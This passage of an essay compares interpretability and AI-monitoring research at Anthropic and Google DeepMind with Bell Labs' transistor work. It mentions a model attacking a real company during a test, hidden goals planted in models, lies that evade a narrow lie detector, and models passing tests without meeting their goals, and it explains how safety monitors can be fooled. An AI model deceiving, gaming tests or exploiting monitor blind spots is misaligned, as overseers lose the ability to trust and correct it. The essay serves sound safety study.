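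Anthropic now monitors models in use with systems based on tools like these, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Training helps explain why, because it rewards a text description for letting the second copy rebuild the numbers but does not directly reward it for being true. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critical post, points out that the first copy can make things up, and that nobody can trace which part of the activations led to which part of the text. Such an error could be disastrous if it makes a dangerous plan sound harmless, while a false alarm would only waste an investigator's time.

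A few weeks before 2027, Anthropic can detect some problems it would once have missed, but it has not reached Amodei's target.

### What would 18 months have meant at Bell Labs?

In the 1930s, Becker put a mesh into copper oxide to try to make an amplifier, without knowing how the material worked. The steering vector looks rather similar, because Lindsey's team had a very incomplete idea of what was going on inside Sonnet, but unlike Becker's mesh, it worked. Bell's engineers also used methods that they could not explain. One of these, the chemical treatment of the germanium surface, stopped working for about a week soon after the transistor's invention. Gao fears that tools like the steering vector could fail in the same way, and losing a safety monitor for a week could matter far more than losing transistors for that long.

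Anthropic's investigations are more like the surface-state research of 1946 and 1947, when Bell's physicists studied surfaces because an amplifier had failed. Failures such as an alignment test that suddenly shows no misalignment, or a model that attacks a real company during a test, likewise give researchers a reason to study something they might otherwise have ignored. But Bardeen spent about five months studying why Shockley's amplifier had failed, whereas a team that needs a working test before the next model comes out has a strong incentive to stop at the first fix.

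An 18-month limit on the surface research, counted from Bardeen's proposal of surface states in March 1946, would have run out in September 1947. By then the group's best field effect was still far too weak, and Brattain and Gibney did not get a field past the surface states until November. A manager who judged the work only by its progress toward an amplifier could easily have ended it in September.

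Nanda's rules would have been more lenient, because they let researchers validate an idea by testing a prediction, as Shockley and Brattain did with contact potentials. Lindsey's 6 to 18 months is also a guide for choosing work, and he did not say projects must end after that time.

Wartime radar may be a better comparison than either Becker's mesh or the surface research, because the urgent work on radar detectors also produced the materials for the transistor. If Anthropic's work on monitors has a similar effect, it will give the company better tools and many real cases that would help anyone who later tries to explain models more fully.

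But the same urgency was one reason Purdue missed the transistor, because Bray's odd resistance measurements were not a priority for a radar project. An interpretability team with an 18-month horizon could miss an important clue in the same way. Lindsey's habit of following up whatever looks strange gives some protection, as long as his team still has time for it despite the demand for monitors and investigations.

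### Proxy tasks and power gain

Testing on a proxy task can be as quick as measuring power gain. But Bardeen and Brattain wanted power gain itself, whereas interpretability researchers have to argue that success on a proxy task matters for the end goal. Even the 8 percent for Sonnet needs interpretation in a way that a measurement of power gain does not. Google DeepMind raises the possibility that the steering vector itself contained some misaligned concepts, so that subtracting it caused part of the bad behavior instead of revealing it, though the team doubts that this happened.

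Proxy tasks also become less informative as people try harder to do well on them. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review of the pragmatic program, considers this the program's main risk. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model writes that it ought to lie. Such a detector could score perfectly on a test where models write this before lying, yet miss every lie told without it. The team's remedy is to keep asking how doing well on the task could stop serving the end goal, and to change the task when that happens. A model might also learn to pass a test without meeting the goal behind it, a risk Bell's physicists did not face with germanium.

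The repeater in the first transatlantic telephone cable is a closer parallel to a safety monitor. Its engineers could not test twenty years of service directly either, so they used vacuum tubes with a long record of reliability. AI developers cannot easily do the same, because a monitor that has worked reliably for a year did so on models the company may already have replaced.

Failure on a proxy task is easier to interpret than success. If autoencoders are worse than a linear probe at spotting harmful requests, there is less reason to expect them to be the best way to spot a carefully hidden plan. This isn't proof, since autoencoders may suit some tasks better than others, but Google's researchers learned more from this comparison than from months of lowering the reconstruction error.

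Some proxy tasks can test understanding directly. In one, researchers train a hidden goal into a model, and colleagues who do not know the goal try to find it. Because the first group knows the answer, it can score the second. The first human teams to try this had access to the training data, and some succeeded essentially by searching it cleverly for suspicious documents. The agents that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues equipped with text descriptions could sometimes work out what was wrong with a model without seeing its training data. That is much better evidence that the tool detects something inside the model. However, researchers had planted the problem deliberately, and one that arose in ordinary training might be harder to find.
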